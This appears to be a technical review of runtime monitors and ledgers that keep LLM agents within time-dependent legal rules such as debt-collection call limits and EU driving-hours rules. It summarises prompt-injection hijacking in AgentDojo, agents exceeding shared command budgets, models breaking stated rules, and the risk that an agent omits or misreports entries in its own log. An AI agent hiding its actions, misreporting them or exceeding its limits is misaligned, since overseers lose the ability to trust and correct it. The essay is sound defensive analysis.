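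Deadlines cause a different problem. ContrAgent updates its verdicts when an event arrives and settles outstanding duties when the session ends. But the collector must send a written notice within five days of the first contact, and that deadline may pass between sessions, when no event occurs. To detect a missed deadline then, the monitor would need a timer that adds the passing of the deadline to the trace.

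### What the guarantee covers

A monitor can guarantee compliance only with the rules written for it. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs in which an agent had done something forbidden, and their contracts detected 75.1% of them. Giving the monitor perfect information for its most influential label raised detection only to 75.4%. They conclude that the remaining quarter of the breaches went undetected because the contracts did not cover them, even though SOPBench supplies its procedures in an explicit, structured form. A statute with exceptions and official commentary would be harder to cover. Even a complete set of rules would not stop an agent from taking lawful actions that lead to a position where every next action is unlawful.

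The labels also have to be correct. Labeling is easy on SOPBench because the important labels record whether the agent called a tool and whether the tool reported success. For a debt collector, software has to determine whether a call reached a person or voicemail. If it labels a conversation as voicemail, no waiting period begins, and the monitor will allow an unlawful call the next day, even though it applies the rule correctly. ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report events accurately.

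Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data its functions read. That assumption fails if a human colleague can telephone the same consumer between the check and the agent's call.

A monitor cannot check some rules by counting. ContrAgent's contracts check what is visible in the structure of tool calls, and Xiao and colleagues say that harm in free text needs a separate check. A voice agent could stay within both numerical limits and still insult the consumer in every call. The learned agent, another model or a person would therefore still have to ensure compliance with Regulation F's general ban on harassment.

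### What current benchmarks leave untested

The rules in τ-bench and SOPBench mostly concern the order of actions and whether they are permitted within one conversation, such as identifying the customer before opening an account. All the relevant history fits in that conversation, so success on these tasks is weak evidence that an agent can follow a rule that counts calls over a week or driving hours over two weeks.

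The recordings that researchers use to test agent security are even less suitable. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed three collections of them through MonPoly, a monitor whose temporal logic can handle data and time limits. Their five general rules each require earlier approval for a risky kind of act, such as deleting data or sending money. On AgentDojo, a collection of runs in which planted text tries to hijack the agent, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The rules flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs in its banking tasks.

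The monitor flagged every payment because AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so the condition "unless someone approved it earlier" was never met; the logic itself was not at fault. A list of forbidden keywords would have produced the same verdicts. None of the three collections records timestamps, so no rule with a look-back window can be tested on them as they stand. Kekatos and colleagues propose a twelve-field format for future recordings.

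A newer test, *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a legal rule about the past. Language models traded shares in a simulated market for ten days, making three decisions a day. Two of the five market settings bar a trader from reselling shares on the day it bought them, a restriction modelled on Chinese stock-exchange rules. A program with a ledger checks every order and rejects unlawful ones, so it works as a hybrid monitor. In one run, a model tried to sell all 900 of its shares, although it had bought 100 of them that day and the price had moved beyond the daily limit. The model had mentioned the price limit in its explanation and declared that the order complied.

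The monitor rejected 8.9% of the orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. These models are much more capable than those in the Agent-C tests, but they still propose acts that a simple program can recognise as forbidden. The monitor rejected more orders when the instructions were to trade aggressively. It rejected 14.6% of GPT-6 Astra's orders with an aggressive persona and 3.2% with a conservative one.

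These percentages are an imperfect measure of how well the models follow rules about their own past, because they also include breaches of price limits and orders the trader could not afford. GPT-6 Astra's low rate may also be partly due to inactivity, since it placed no orders in about 42% of sessions. The models received no earlier messages, and the standard prompt did not state how many shares they had bought that day, so they sometimes lacked the fact the rule depends on. When Luo and colleagues added the missing ledger figures, the rates were 7.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable, but there were too few matched sessions to show whether the added figures had helped.

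The resale rule is also much simpler than the debt-call rule. The count of newly bought shares resets after each trading day, so the monitor needs only one counter per trader. A comparable test for a debt collector would have to simulate several weeks of calls over many sessions, include calls by human colleagues, and reveal days after a call that the number belonged to a stranger. It would also have to count permitted calls that the monitor blocked, because otherwise a monitor that blocked every call would get a perfect score.

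## Who keeps the record more reliably, and whose acts it must contain

The monitors described so far take their history from a log that other software keeps. It would be simpler to give a language model the log and the rule and ask whether the next act is lawful, because nobody would have to write a formula or a counter. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tests this idea by comparing language models that judge a whole log with a procedure that uses the model only to recognise single events.

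### Labelling events and reasoning over them

Their procedure is called TRAC, for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. It needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, and it repeats four operations at each step:

1. A labeller, which can be a language model, decides which of a fixed set of statements are true of this step, such as "the agent loads package 2".
2. A program takes the rule, written in linear temporal logic, and rewrites it as what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy.
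3. If nothing remains to satisfy, the verdict is "satisfied". If the remainder is impossible, the verdict is "violated". Otherwise the rule is still undecided.
4. After a final verdict, the program restores the original rule so that it can detect further breaches.

Without its five-day deadline, the collector's duty to send a notice after first contacting a consumer can be written as "always, if there is a first contact, there is eventually a notice". On the day of the contact, the program adds "eventually a notice" to this rule, and it removes the addition when the notice goes out. The rewritten rule therefore also serves as a readable list of open duties, and a developer can add another rule during a run without rebuilding an automaton. Alamdari and colleagues prove that with perfect labels, every verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is correct, although the program sometimes reports "undecided"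 when the outcome is already certain.

For the test, language-model agents produced logs in three simulated worlds. In one, they delivered 20 packages by truck under 27 rules, such as delivering package 3 before package 2. In a cooking game, an agent could take the knife only if it would cut something within the next four steps. In a science laboratory, it had to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box. The agents had these rules in their instructions but sometimes broke them. Each auditing method then had to find every breach over 40 runs.

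TRAC had the highest F1 score in all three worlds. Even with a small labeller, it matched or beat the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges examples of compliance and violation did not close the gap. Listing the statements that were true at each step did not reliably help them either, so their main difficulty was reasoning about the order of events rather than recognising them.

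The labellers were right 98% to 99% of the time in the laboratory and 87% to 99% in the kitchen, but only 77% to 79% with the trucks, where the strongest model did no better than the rest. One possible reason is that some of the facts there, such as whether an area of the truck is free, depend on earlier steps.

The comparison favours TRAC in one respect. TRAC received each rule as a finished formula, and the correct answers came from running it on perfect labels, while the judges had only the English sentences. A judge that read the knife rule differently would have lost points for it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about whether TRAC or the judges reason better once the meaning of a rule is settled.

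### Distance, number of rules and number of facts

Alamdari and colleagues built artificial logs to see where the judges fail. Every step in these logs lists an unrelated animal, shape, colour and number. The simple rule required one event and then another at any later point. The complex rule was a tree of alternatives with 16 possible sequences. Half the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50%.

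| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between the relevant events, from 1 to 1,000 | Smaller models declined from a gap of about 10 and ended near guessing; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models declined too |
| Rules to judge at once, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models declined markedly | Frontier models declined too |
| Facts reported at each step | Smaller models declined; frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models declined too |

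Stating the rule in more exact English, or adding the formula, did not reliably help.

"Frontier" here means models from 2025 or earlier. The study used GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For the artificial logs, it asked them to answer only "valid" or "invalid", which probably understates what some of them could do if they wrote out their reasoning first. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) finds that step-by-step reasoning substantially improves counting over long texts, apparently because the model lists the relevant records as it counts.

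### Warning the agent before a breach

A second version of TRAC tries to prevent breaches. Before each act, it samples several ways the agent might continue over the next three steps, checks them against the rules, and estimates the risk as the share that contain a breach. If the risk passes a threshold, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways. It can draw five candidate acts and choose the one with the fewest predicted breaches, add the unfinished part of the rule to the prompt and tell the agent to double-check, or hand the step to another copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules.

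These interventions consistently lowered the breach rate, and at least one of them helped in every combination of model and world. Task rewards did not fall significantly. However, Alamdari and colleagues chose models weak enough that breaches were not rare, so a stronger agent would have less to gain. A warned agent can still break the rule, whereas Agent-C and ContrAgent block the forbidden call.

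### The strongest models of late 2026

Newer models do very well on short, complete logs. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gave GPT-6 Sol 60-event logs in which three teams made, reverted and reapplied changes to one shared setting. The model named the current version in 40 of 40 cases, even at low reasoning effort.

Long logs are still a problem for language models. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other commercial models on inputs of 512,000 tokens. All were close to perfect at finding a stated fact. But when they had to track balls under swapped cups, coins moving between piles, or orders in a market, they often did no better than simple guessing strategies. The models were instructed not to rely on code and had limited room for reasoning.

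*GlobeBench* by Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) tests whether a model can read a history of actions and predict exactly how the environment will respond to the next one. GPT-6 Astra did best but succeeded on only 49.57% of the tasks, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.13%. All 20 models did worse when the deciding event was more than 40 turns back. On 952 tasks where the action also changed things it did not name, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 33.5% of the time. One wrong value anywhere in the predicted response counts as failure, so these figures can't be read as error rates for a yes-or-no legal question. Most tasks with distant events were also hard in other ways, so distance may explain only part of the drop.

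Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, test something much closer to a legal question. They gave models a log of grants, withdrawals, reinstatements and expiries and asked whether a service may act now. They tested only open models. Qwen2.5-14B scored 83% after 8 events and 48% after 256, where guessing gives 50%. The stronger gpt-oss-120b scored 95% after 256 events and 87% after 1,024. When code had already worked out the current permissions from the log, gpt-oss-120b scored 99% after 1,024 events, with about a twentieth as many input tokens.

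The smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, read events accurately but had trouble applying the updates they required. Shown one line at a time, it interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly. When code applied the rule to those interpretations, the model answered 80% of questions correctly after 256 events, compared with 59% when it had to apply the same updates itself. Guo and Guo also asked it to keep a running ledger, and by the end only 8 of 80 ledgers mentioned the permission in question. The model still had space, but it had dropped entries it judged inactive and never restored them. A debt-collection agent that tidied its notes this way could delete last Thursday's conversation while that conversation still barred the next call.

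These results support having a language model interpret messy events and code do the counting. They do not show that a strong model would miscount seven calls. Guo and Guo found that a retriever that selected only the relevant log lines did as well as state kept by code at 256 events. For the debt-call rule, those lines would contain a handful of dates, which a current model could very probably compare correctly, but a program would have to select them. A model that writes and runs its own counting script is also relying on a program, which people can inspect and reuse.

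### What a session log leaves out

Better counting does not help if the log is incomplete. Heng proves that an agent can guarantee a valid act only if at least one act is valid in every situation it cannot tell apart from the current one. Suppose a voice agent's own log shows three calls this week, and a human colleague may have placed none or four. Not calling complies with the limits in both cases, so the agent can guarantee compliance by never calling again, but then it cannot do its job.

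Heng also hid the last event of the 60-event logs, which left three equally possible answers, and required the agent to give one. GPT-6 Sol was right in 12 to 17 of 40 cases, close to chance. More reasoning, a second agent as verifier and a majority vote did not significantly improve the score, but adding one sentence that stated the current version restored it to 40 of 40. In a companion study, Claude Haiku 5.5 named the version from before the hidden event in 76 of 80 cases. A collector's agent that made the same error would assume that a call missing from its log was never placed.

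Ordinary deployments routinely create such gaps. A new session starts with an empty context. Within a long session, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains, a sliding window discards old text, and the model cannot always retrieve the text that remains. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) note that models cannot see the state of their own context, and report that they work better when a dashboard shows them what is present and what is archived. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) include missing session history among the causes of breaches by agents whose acts look proper on the facts available to them.

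A log can also be complete but cover the wrong acts. In one of Heng's experiments, a guard meant to enforce a limit of about 20 commands made no difference because it counted entries in an internal ledger, while the teams issued between 22 and 67 shell commands. A debt collector would make the same mistake by counting the notes that agents file after calls instead of the calls that the telephone system places.

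### Two agents under one limit

Suppose two copies of a company's voice agent pursue the same consumer about the same debt. Each places one unanswered call a day from Monday 3 August to Thursday 6 August. Each agent's log shows four calls, which is under the limit of seven, but the company has placed eight and is presumed to have violated Regulation F. In general, if *m* agents each stay within a limit of *k*, their employer can reach *m* × *k*.

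The copies can break the seven-day waiting period even sooner, after the company has placed only two calls. If one copy speaks with the consumer on Monday, a call by the other on Tuesday breaks the rule, even though the second copy has never spoken to the consumer.

The rule determines whose acts the record must contain. Regulation F counts calls by all of a collector's people and programs together. The European driving rules count hours by driver, so someone who drives for two haulage companies has one weekly limit and must give each company enough information to comply. The Internal Revenue Service also applies the American wash-sale rule when the taxpayer's spouse, or a corporation the taxpayer controls, buys the replacement shares. An agent that trades for one spouse would therefore need the other's purchases in its record.

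A court may add up what a company's employees know as well as what they do. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a US federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that a bank's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know. Other courts have been reluctant to combine knowledge like this, and it is unsettled whether they would do so for facts held by different software agents. A debt collector has a more immediate reason to connect its agents' records. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act excuses an unintentional violation caused by a genuine error, but only if the collector maintained procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. A company whose agents cannot access records of each other's calls would struggle to show it had such procedures.

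Each entry in the record therefore needs to identify which agent acted, for whom, towards which person and about which debt. The agent's identifier helps engineers find the faulty copy, but the limit must apply to the company, because otherwise starting a new copy would reset the count. European law prevents drivers from doing the equivalent with tachographs by allowing each driver only one valid card. A company can create another agent in seconds, so an agent's identifier is useful for a legal limit only if it leads back to a person or company that cannot be duplicated so easily.

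### Ledgers and quotas

Letting every agent see the shared total is not enough to keep them within the limit. If the limit is seven calls and two agents read a total of six at the same moment, each correctly concludes that it may make one more, and their two calls bring the total to eight.

Heng tested several arrangements, five times each, with teams of GPT-6 Sol agents that shared a budget of 20 commands. In each team, a planner, an executor and a verifier worked on one task.

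| Arrangement | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| No shared control | 5 of 5 |
| Agents see the live total | 4 of 5 |
| A ledger refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 and 6 | 0 of 5 |

The two zeros follow from the design, because the software blocked every command past the limit. Agents that could see the total usually exceeded the limit anyway, although the median number of commands fell from 70 to 29. The teams with quotas made slightly more progress on the task than those with the ledger, but other settings also differed between them.

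For the debt-call rule, a ledger would have to check the count and reserve the next call in one indivisible step. Quotas would also work for the count: one agent gets four calls in any seven days and the other gets three. But the waiting period can't be divided, because a conversation with either agent has to stop both from calling. The agents therefore need a shared record of at least those conversations.

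The agent must also act on the current entry. In customer-service tests, Heng changed a fact after the agent had read it but before the agent used it. The agent used the old version in 10 of 10 runs, even with an ordinary policy check in place. A monitor that stored what the agent had read, and compared it with the current record before each change the agent made, prevented all ten errors. A collector would need the same protection when the consumer calls a human colleague while the voice agent is preparing to dial.

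Network failures can also leave an agent unsure what it has done. If it tells the telephone system to dial and receives no reply, the call may or may not have gone out, and trying again may place a second one. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, represent a budget as credits, each held by only one agent at a time, and prove that the total stays the same despite crashes, repeated messages and broken connections. A collector could issue seven such credits for each person and debt, and make each one available again seven days after the call that used it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every act passes through a gateway that checks the credits.

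The ledger must be kept at a level of the organisation that covers everyone who acts under the limit. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a system that keeps running balances for an agent, its workflow and the customer that owns both, and that refuses or escalates any act that would exceed one of them. A supplier's own limits are too narrow for this. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, points out that OpenAI's cap on the length of a response cannot enforce a total across several providers. A collector that rents voice agents from two vendors would have the same problem limiting its total number of calls.

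Rules, like facts, can be scattered across agents. In tests of eight models, *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) gave each agent knowledge of only its own department. Violation rates ranged from 13.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.5% for GPT-5.4-mini, and the violations were concentrated where data crossed from one department to another. The cautious models had low violation rates but completed fewer tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a monitor called FORGE whose rules can follow a chain of events from one agent to the next, so a decision can depend on what another agent did.

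### Agents without a common clock

A single ledger puts acts in one order, but agents that only exchange messages have no such order because their clocks can disagree and messages can arrive late. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, therefore evaluates a rule only on events that the deciding agent could already have learned about.

Bollig's example is an agent that merges new code once a testing agent has reported success. Suppose a later test fails, but the merging agent decides before the report of that failure arrives. A central log would show the failure before the decision, but the merging agent could not have acted on it, so his monitor allows the merge.

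Each agent keeps a *vector clock*, a list of how many events it has learned about from each agent, including itself. It sends the list with each message, and the receiver compares it with its own list and keeps the larger number in each position. Bollig gives a machine-checked proof that an agent can evaluate the rules correctly from this local information.

Such a monitor suits rules that depend on what an agent knew, such as a duty that begins when the agent receives a refusal. It does not suit the seven-call limit, because Regulation F counts a colleague's call even if the agent doesn't know about it. Bollig makes the same point about code, where agents must synchronise before merging if the policy requires all tests to have finished. For a hard limit on a company's total, agents must synchronise through a ledger, credits or quotas.

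### Protecting the log from its subject

An agent should not write the log of its own conduct. Guo and Guo's ledgers show that a model can lose entries even with no motive to omit them, and an agent with a repayment target has such a motive. The telephone gateway should therefore write each entry before it dials, and the agent should be able to read the log but not edit it.

Engineers can make later changes visible with a *hash chain*. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short code that changes unpredictably if the text changes. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, the system stores

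*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

In a hash chain, altering or deleting one entry changes every later code. If the company regularly sends the latest code to an auditor, it cannot rewrite older entries unnoticed. The chain does not reveal a call that nobody logged, so the auditor should also compare the log with the telephone carrier's records.

The record also needs protection against an agent misdescribing its own acts. A tachograph automatically detects when a truck is moving, but when the truck is stationary, the driver selects whether the time is rest or other work. Similarly, a voice agent may classify its own calls by reporting whether it reached a person or a voicemail system. A separate labeller working from the audio would remove the agent's opportunity to misreport, but would make some errors of its own.

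### How long to keep it

Some laws require companies to keep these records for a year or more. Regulation F requires a debt collector to keep evidence of its compliance until three years after its last collection activity on the debt, and European haulage companies must keep tachograph data for at least twelve months. These records also contain personal data, such as where people were, whom they spoke to and what they owed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data only as long as necessary for the purpose it is used for, and gives people a right to have their data erased.

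The right to erasure does not apply where another law requires the company to keep the data or where the company needs them for legal claims, which reduces the conflict between the two demands. The conflict is harder to avoid when the required retention period has ended but the rule still depends on earlier acts. Regulation F's limit of one contact with a neighbour has no end date, so a European version would give a collector a reason to keep a record of that contact indefinitely.

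A company can reduce the conflict by keeping the detailed log only while corrections and disputes are likely, then replacing it with a summary of only what future decisions need. For the neighbour, the summary would say that the one permitted contact has taken place. Once the log is deleted, however, nobody can correct the summary if an entry turns out to have been wrong.

Deleting an entry also complicates checking the hash chain, because an auditor cannot recompute a hash without the original entry. The usual solution is to chain only the hashes and store the entries separately, so that the company can delete an entry and leave the chain intact. But someone who can guess the deleted text, such as a known telephone number and a date, could confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the stored hash. The system should therefore add a long random value to each entry before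 hashing it, and delete that value together with the entry.

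## Whether the code says what the law says

Even with a complete and accurate record, a rule engine or monitor can reach the wrong verdict if its code does not match the law. Where an article of the law leaves a question open, the programmer who encodes it has to answer that question, because the program must return a verdict on every record. Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues (2018), in *When logic lays down the law*, object that programmers then decide what is lawful in place of legislators.

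The European driving rules, Regulation 561/2006, are hard to apply when a digital tachograph does the calculating, even though they consist mostly of numbers and define their main terms. Guintchev and colleagues list judgments from Spain, France and Germany in disputes over these rules.

### A ten-hour day across midnight on Sunday

Article 6.1 lets a driver extend the nine-hour driving day to ten hours "not more than twice during the week". The week is a calendar week, but the driving day runs from one rest to the next. If a driver sets off on Sunday evening and has driven ten hours by the time he stops on Monday morning, he has used one extended day, but the regulation does not settle which week it belongs to.

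Müller and Joosten count an extended driving day that runs from Sunday into Monday in the week that starts on that Monday. Programs that read tachograph data handle such days differently. Police Controller lets its user pick the week or have the program choose whichever gives the lowest fine. Inelo's TachoScan has a tick-box for a driver with two extended days in each of two consecutive weeks and a fifth that crosses the boundary between them. When the box is ticked, TachoScan reports no offence. Counting the fifth day in either week would give that week three extended days, so ticking the box in effect counts it in neither.

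The table applies four readings to three drivers. The numbers are counts of extended days inside the first week, across the boundary between the two weeks, and inside the second week.

| How the boundary day counts | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the week that starts on Monday | lawful | offence | offence |
| In the week that ends on Sunday | offence | lawful | offence |
| In whichever week suits the driver | lawful | lawful | offence |
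| In neither week | lawful | lawful | lawful |

If the driver may choose which week a day that crosses a week boundary counts in, a decision in one week can affect a much later one. For example, a driver might have two extended days inside week 1, one inside each later week, and one across every boundary. Week 1 has then reached its limit of two, so the first boundary day has to count in week 2. That fills week 2, so the next boundary day has to count in week 3, and the same happens every week after that. A second extended day inside week 20 is then an offence, although it would have been lawful if the driver had taken one fewer in week 1. Fixing the week in which boundary days count avoids this chain, but some drivers would then be convicted who would be cleared under another reading.

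Some software also defines a week differently from the regulation. Wialon's *Work and Rest Routine for Drivers*, the manual for a fleet-tracking program, describes a "working week" that runs from the first shift after one weekly rest to the end of the next weekly rest. The program uses this week for most of its weekly limits. Under this definition, no working day could be split between two weeks, but a company that applied it to Article 6.1 would restart the count at a different time than the regulation does.

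### One missing hour, months later

Article 8.6 lets a driver cut a weekly rest from 45 hours to as little as 24 if he makes up the difference "before the end of the third week following the week in question". Under the 2006 wording, he may not do this in two consecutive weeks.

In an example from de Almeida Borges and colleagues, a driver takes weekly rests of 44, 45, 45, 45, 24 and 45 hours. He owes one hour from week 1. If he has no other rest to spare, he must take that hour from a later weekly rest, which then lasts only 44 hours and counts as reduced.

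- If he takes the hour in week 2, weeks 1 and 2 are both reduced, which is unlawful.
- If he takes it in week 4, weeks 4 and 5 are both reduced.
- If he takes it in week 3, he owes an hour from week 3 and has to find it in week 4, 5 or 6. Week 5 is already at the 24-hour minimum, and a reduction in week 4 or 6 would put two reduced weeks side by side.

The six weeks together are therefore unlawful. Without the last week, the record could still be lawful, because the driver could move the shortfall to week 3 and make it up with a long rest in week 6. Without the first week, there would be no missing hour to carry forward.

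Adding more 45-hour weeks in the middle does not help, because the debt can move forward by at most three weeks at a time, and the 24-hour week blocks three weeks in a row (its own and the one on either side). A rest that was one hour short can therefore make a record unlawful months later.

Article 8.9 creates a similar chain. A weekly rest that falls in two weeks may count "in either week, but not in both". Jespersen and colleagues imagine a driver who takes his first weekly rest from midday on Sunday until the following Saturday. If it counts for the first week, he has no weekly rest in the second, although he rested for nearly all of it. Another such rest, starting the next day, can count for the second week, but that leaves the third without one. He can go on like this for over a year. By then the company may have deleted the record of the first week, the only one in which he rested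 too little. If he then skips a rest, the remaining records look lawful.

### Rest taken in advance

A driver who expects a hard week may want to rest longer this week and take a short weekly rest in the next. Article 8.6 sets a latest date for making up the missed hours but no earliest date. Jespersen and colleagues point out that, read literally, it would even let a driver count extra rest taken three years before. They have some sympathy for the driver who plans one week ahead, but they note that people cannot save up sleep, so resting in advance does not serve the regulation's purpose.

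Müller and Joosten's automaton does not count extra rest taken before a reduced weekly rest as compensation, because it records a debt only when the reduced rest ends. A court would probably decide the same way, but this rule is narrower than the literal text. Their closing remarks on the encoding cover the Sunday–Monday day and several other ambiguities but not this one, so a reviewer who checked only the documented choices would miss it.

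### Nine hours on the road that count as four and a half

Article 7 requires a 45-minute break "after a driving period of four and a half hours". The regulation defines driving time as the driving activity the tachograph records, and another regulation, 2016/799, specifies how to convert the tachograph's second-by-second records into minutes. Each minute takes the label of its longest uninterrupted activity, or the later one if two tie. A minute between two driving minutes always counts as driving.

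A one-minute stop therefore counts as driving, but a two-minute stop does not. Joosten and Montoya García use this to construct an absurd schedule in which the driver drives for one minute, stops for two, drives for one more, and repeats the sequence 135 times. The schedule takes nine hours but contains exactly four and a half hours of recorded driving, so the driver needs no proper break before the end. They doubt that the legislators wanted this, since the driver would be exhausted. A slow traffic queue could produce a similar record, and a motion sensor cannot distinguish a queue from a rest stop.

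They also found a gap in the definition of daily driving time, which covers driving between two daily rests or between a daily and a weekly rest, but not between two weekly rests. On a literal reading, a driver who works a single day between two weekly rests could drive three stints of four and a half hours, 13.5 hours in all, with 45-minute breaks between them, and the daily limit would not apply because none of that driving counts as "daily driving time".

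### Five hours on two clocks

The regulations require tachographs to use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which includes *leap seconds*, the extra seconds that timekeepers occasionally add to match the Earth's rotation. When Joosten and Montoya García wrote in 2024, all tachographs used Unix time, which ignores leap seconds. The two differed by 27 seconds, so their minutes began at different moments.

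This can change the label of every minute in a record. Joosten and Montoya García report a five-hour pattern that counts entirely as rest in Unix time and entirely as driving in UTC. The following simple pattern has almost exactly this effect:

1. In every other UTC minute, the truck moves from second 15 to second 45. It stands still the rest of the time.
2. On the UTC clock, 30 seconds of driving is the longest activity in that minute, so the minute counts as driving. The minutes in between are entirely still, but they lie between driving minutes and so count as driving too.
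3. On the Unix clock, a minute boundary cuts each movement into pieces of 12 and 18 seconds. Each piece falls in a minute with more than 40 seconds of uninterrupted standstill, so every minute counts as rest.

After five hours, one clock has recorded enough driving to break Article 7 and the other has recorded none, although the truck has actually moved for 75 minutes. Nobody drives like this, but Joosten and Montoya García report differences of around 8% in recorded driving time between the clocks in real data. A lawyer reading the driving rules would probably not think to look for this problem, and an engineer who chose the standard clock of most computers would probably not notice that the choice affects whether a driver has broken the law.

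The language version of the law can also matter. In English, Article 8.2 requires that within 24 hours of the last rest a driver "shall have taken a new daily rest period". Read literally, this means the driver must have finished the new rest by then, which would make every weekly rest unlawful because it lasts longer than a day. Jespersen and colleagues note that the Portuguese version only requires the driver to take the rest within that time.

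### Five legal principles

One response is for legislators to write such laws in a formal language from the start. Guintchev and colleagues compare ordinary and formal language under five principles that bind public authorities.

| Principle | Law in ordinary language | Law in formal language |
|---|---|---|
| Legality: authorities act on the basis of law | Fits legal tradition, but private contractors may settle its meaning without any legal procedure | Allows proof that software matches the specification, but is largely incompatible with current legal systems |
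| Legal certainty: people can foresee the consequences of their acts | Familiar to citizens, but terms are underspecified and "daily" does not mean what people expect | Unambiguous, but most citizens cannot read it |
| No arbitrariness: decisions need sufficient grounds | Programmers resolve ambiguities without justifying their choice | The same facts always give the same result |
| Motivation: authorities give reasons | Supplies words for the reasons, but these may not match what the software did | Running a program gives no reasons, though a proof of correctness partly compensates |
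| Clarity: people can understand rules and decisions | Easy to read, but the software may remain a black box | Unintelligible to most people, and the data behind a decision are hard to retrieve |

Guintchev and colleagues recommend neither formal nor natural language and leave the balance between them to democratic decision. Their case for formal language is weakest on arbitrariness. A program that always counts the boundary day in Monday's week treats all drivers alike, but the choice of Monday may still have no justification. Formal proof does not help, because it shows only that a program matches its specification. They acknowledge that mathematics cannot show that the specification matches what the legislature intended.

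Unlike an authority that issues fines, a company that encodes the law for its own agent binds nobody else with its code. If a court later reads Article 6.1 differently, the company cannot defend itself by showing that its agent followed the code.

### Terms that resist encoding

Some rules are hard to encode even when their text is clear. Regulation F's seven-call limit creates only a rebuttable presumption. If a programmer encodes it as a ban on further calls, the agent will refuse to redial even after a dropped call. If it is encoded as permission for seven calls, the agent may also send so many emails that otherwise lawful calls become harassment. An engine could instead report the presumption and the known facts for and against it. Defeasible rules can represent the factors in the official commentary, but a court may consider others.

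Legal proof also differs from ordinary logic. Jespersen and colleagues describe a person who has certainly committed one of two crimes, each carrying a two-year prison sentence. Logically, the person must serve two years, but a court cannot convict them of either crime if no evidence shows which one they committed.

Other terms depend on judgement about the facts. Joosten and Montoya García imagine a speed limit of 35 km/h in industrial areas when it rains. A satellite receiver can supply the location and a speedometer the speed, but someone has to decide whether slowly drifting mist is rain. Even "driving" requires judgement, since a driver waiting at a red light is driving at zero speed, but one sleeping with the engine on for the air conditioning is not driving.

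### Obeying every plausible reading

A company does not always have to know which reading is right. Let *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ be the sets of records that are lawful under each plausible reading. An agent complies whichever of these readings a court adopts if its record stays in

*L*₁ ∩ *L*₂ ∩ … ∩ *L*ₙ.

For the Sunday–Monday problem, the agent would count a boundary day in both weeks. The driver would lose at most one extended day per boundary, or one hour of driving. The agent would also ignore rest taken in advance, compute driving time on both clocks, and treat any stop shorter than 15 minutes as driving, since 15 minutes is the shortest pause that can form part of a split break. These precautions would cost a haulage company little compared with a dispute over a fine.

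An inspector who wants to avoid punishing a lawful driver should instead impose a fine only if the record is unlawful under every plausible reading. The same law may therefore need one encoding for the agent and a more lenient one for the authority, which is a good reason not to reuse an inspector's software as an agent's monitor.

Caution fails when the possible readings of a rule leave no way to proceed. Joosten and Montoya García quote a Kansas railway rule, possibly apocryphal, under which two trains that met at a crossing both had to stop, and neither could start again until the other had gone. Someone has to reject the literal reading, or both trains stay stopped forever. Caution also protects only against readings the designer has thought of, and the clock problem shows how easily a designer can miss one.

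### Asking a person

An engine that applies several readings of a rule can refer a case to a person when the readings give different results. A person would need to decide the cases of all three drivers in the table, but not those of most drivers. Referral also suits terms such as "harass". Joosten and Montoya García hold that software should not exercise discretionary powers, because a fixed set of rules would stop officials from considering each case individually.

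Referral works best for prohibitions, since the agent can wait for the answer without breaking the rule. Waiting is riskier when the agent is unsure whether it must act. If a collector's agent asks on the fourth day whether it owes a consumer a written notice, and a lawyer replies on the seventh, the five-day deadline has passed. In such a case, the agent should send the notice while it waits, provided that an unnecessary notice does no harm. The company should store each answer with its date and reasons, so that the next identical case gets the same treatment.

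### Language models as translators

Language models can write the code much faster than a team of lawyers and programmers. *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (Constant, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) considers a manufacturer that sells the same self-driving car in France, Australia and the United States. Hard-coding each country's law would take enormous effort, so the paper proposes that a language model turn statutes into decision paths, series of questions that lead to a legal result. A Bayesian network, a model that calculates with probabilities, then helps the car decide. The paper's example uses the California Vehicle Code to determine whether the car may start its engine. The method is also meant to let the manufacturer explain each step of the car's legal reasoning if someone sues. The paper is a proof of principle and does not test how often the translations are right.

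*Code-as-Auditor* measured performance, and its lead over competing systems suggests that translation is improving. But its scores compare a program's verdicts with reference answers. For the ten-hour day across midnight, a reference answer would only record which reading the test's designers preferred, so a model could score 100% even if nothing in its output showed that it had chosen between readings.

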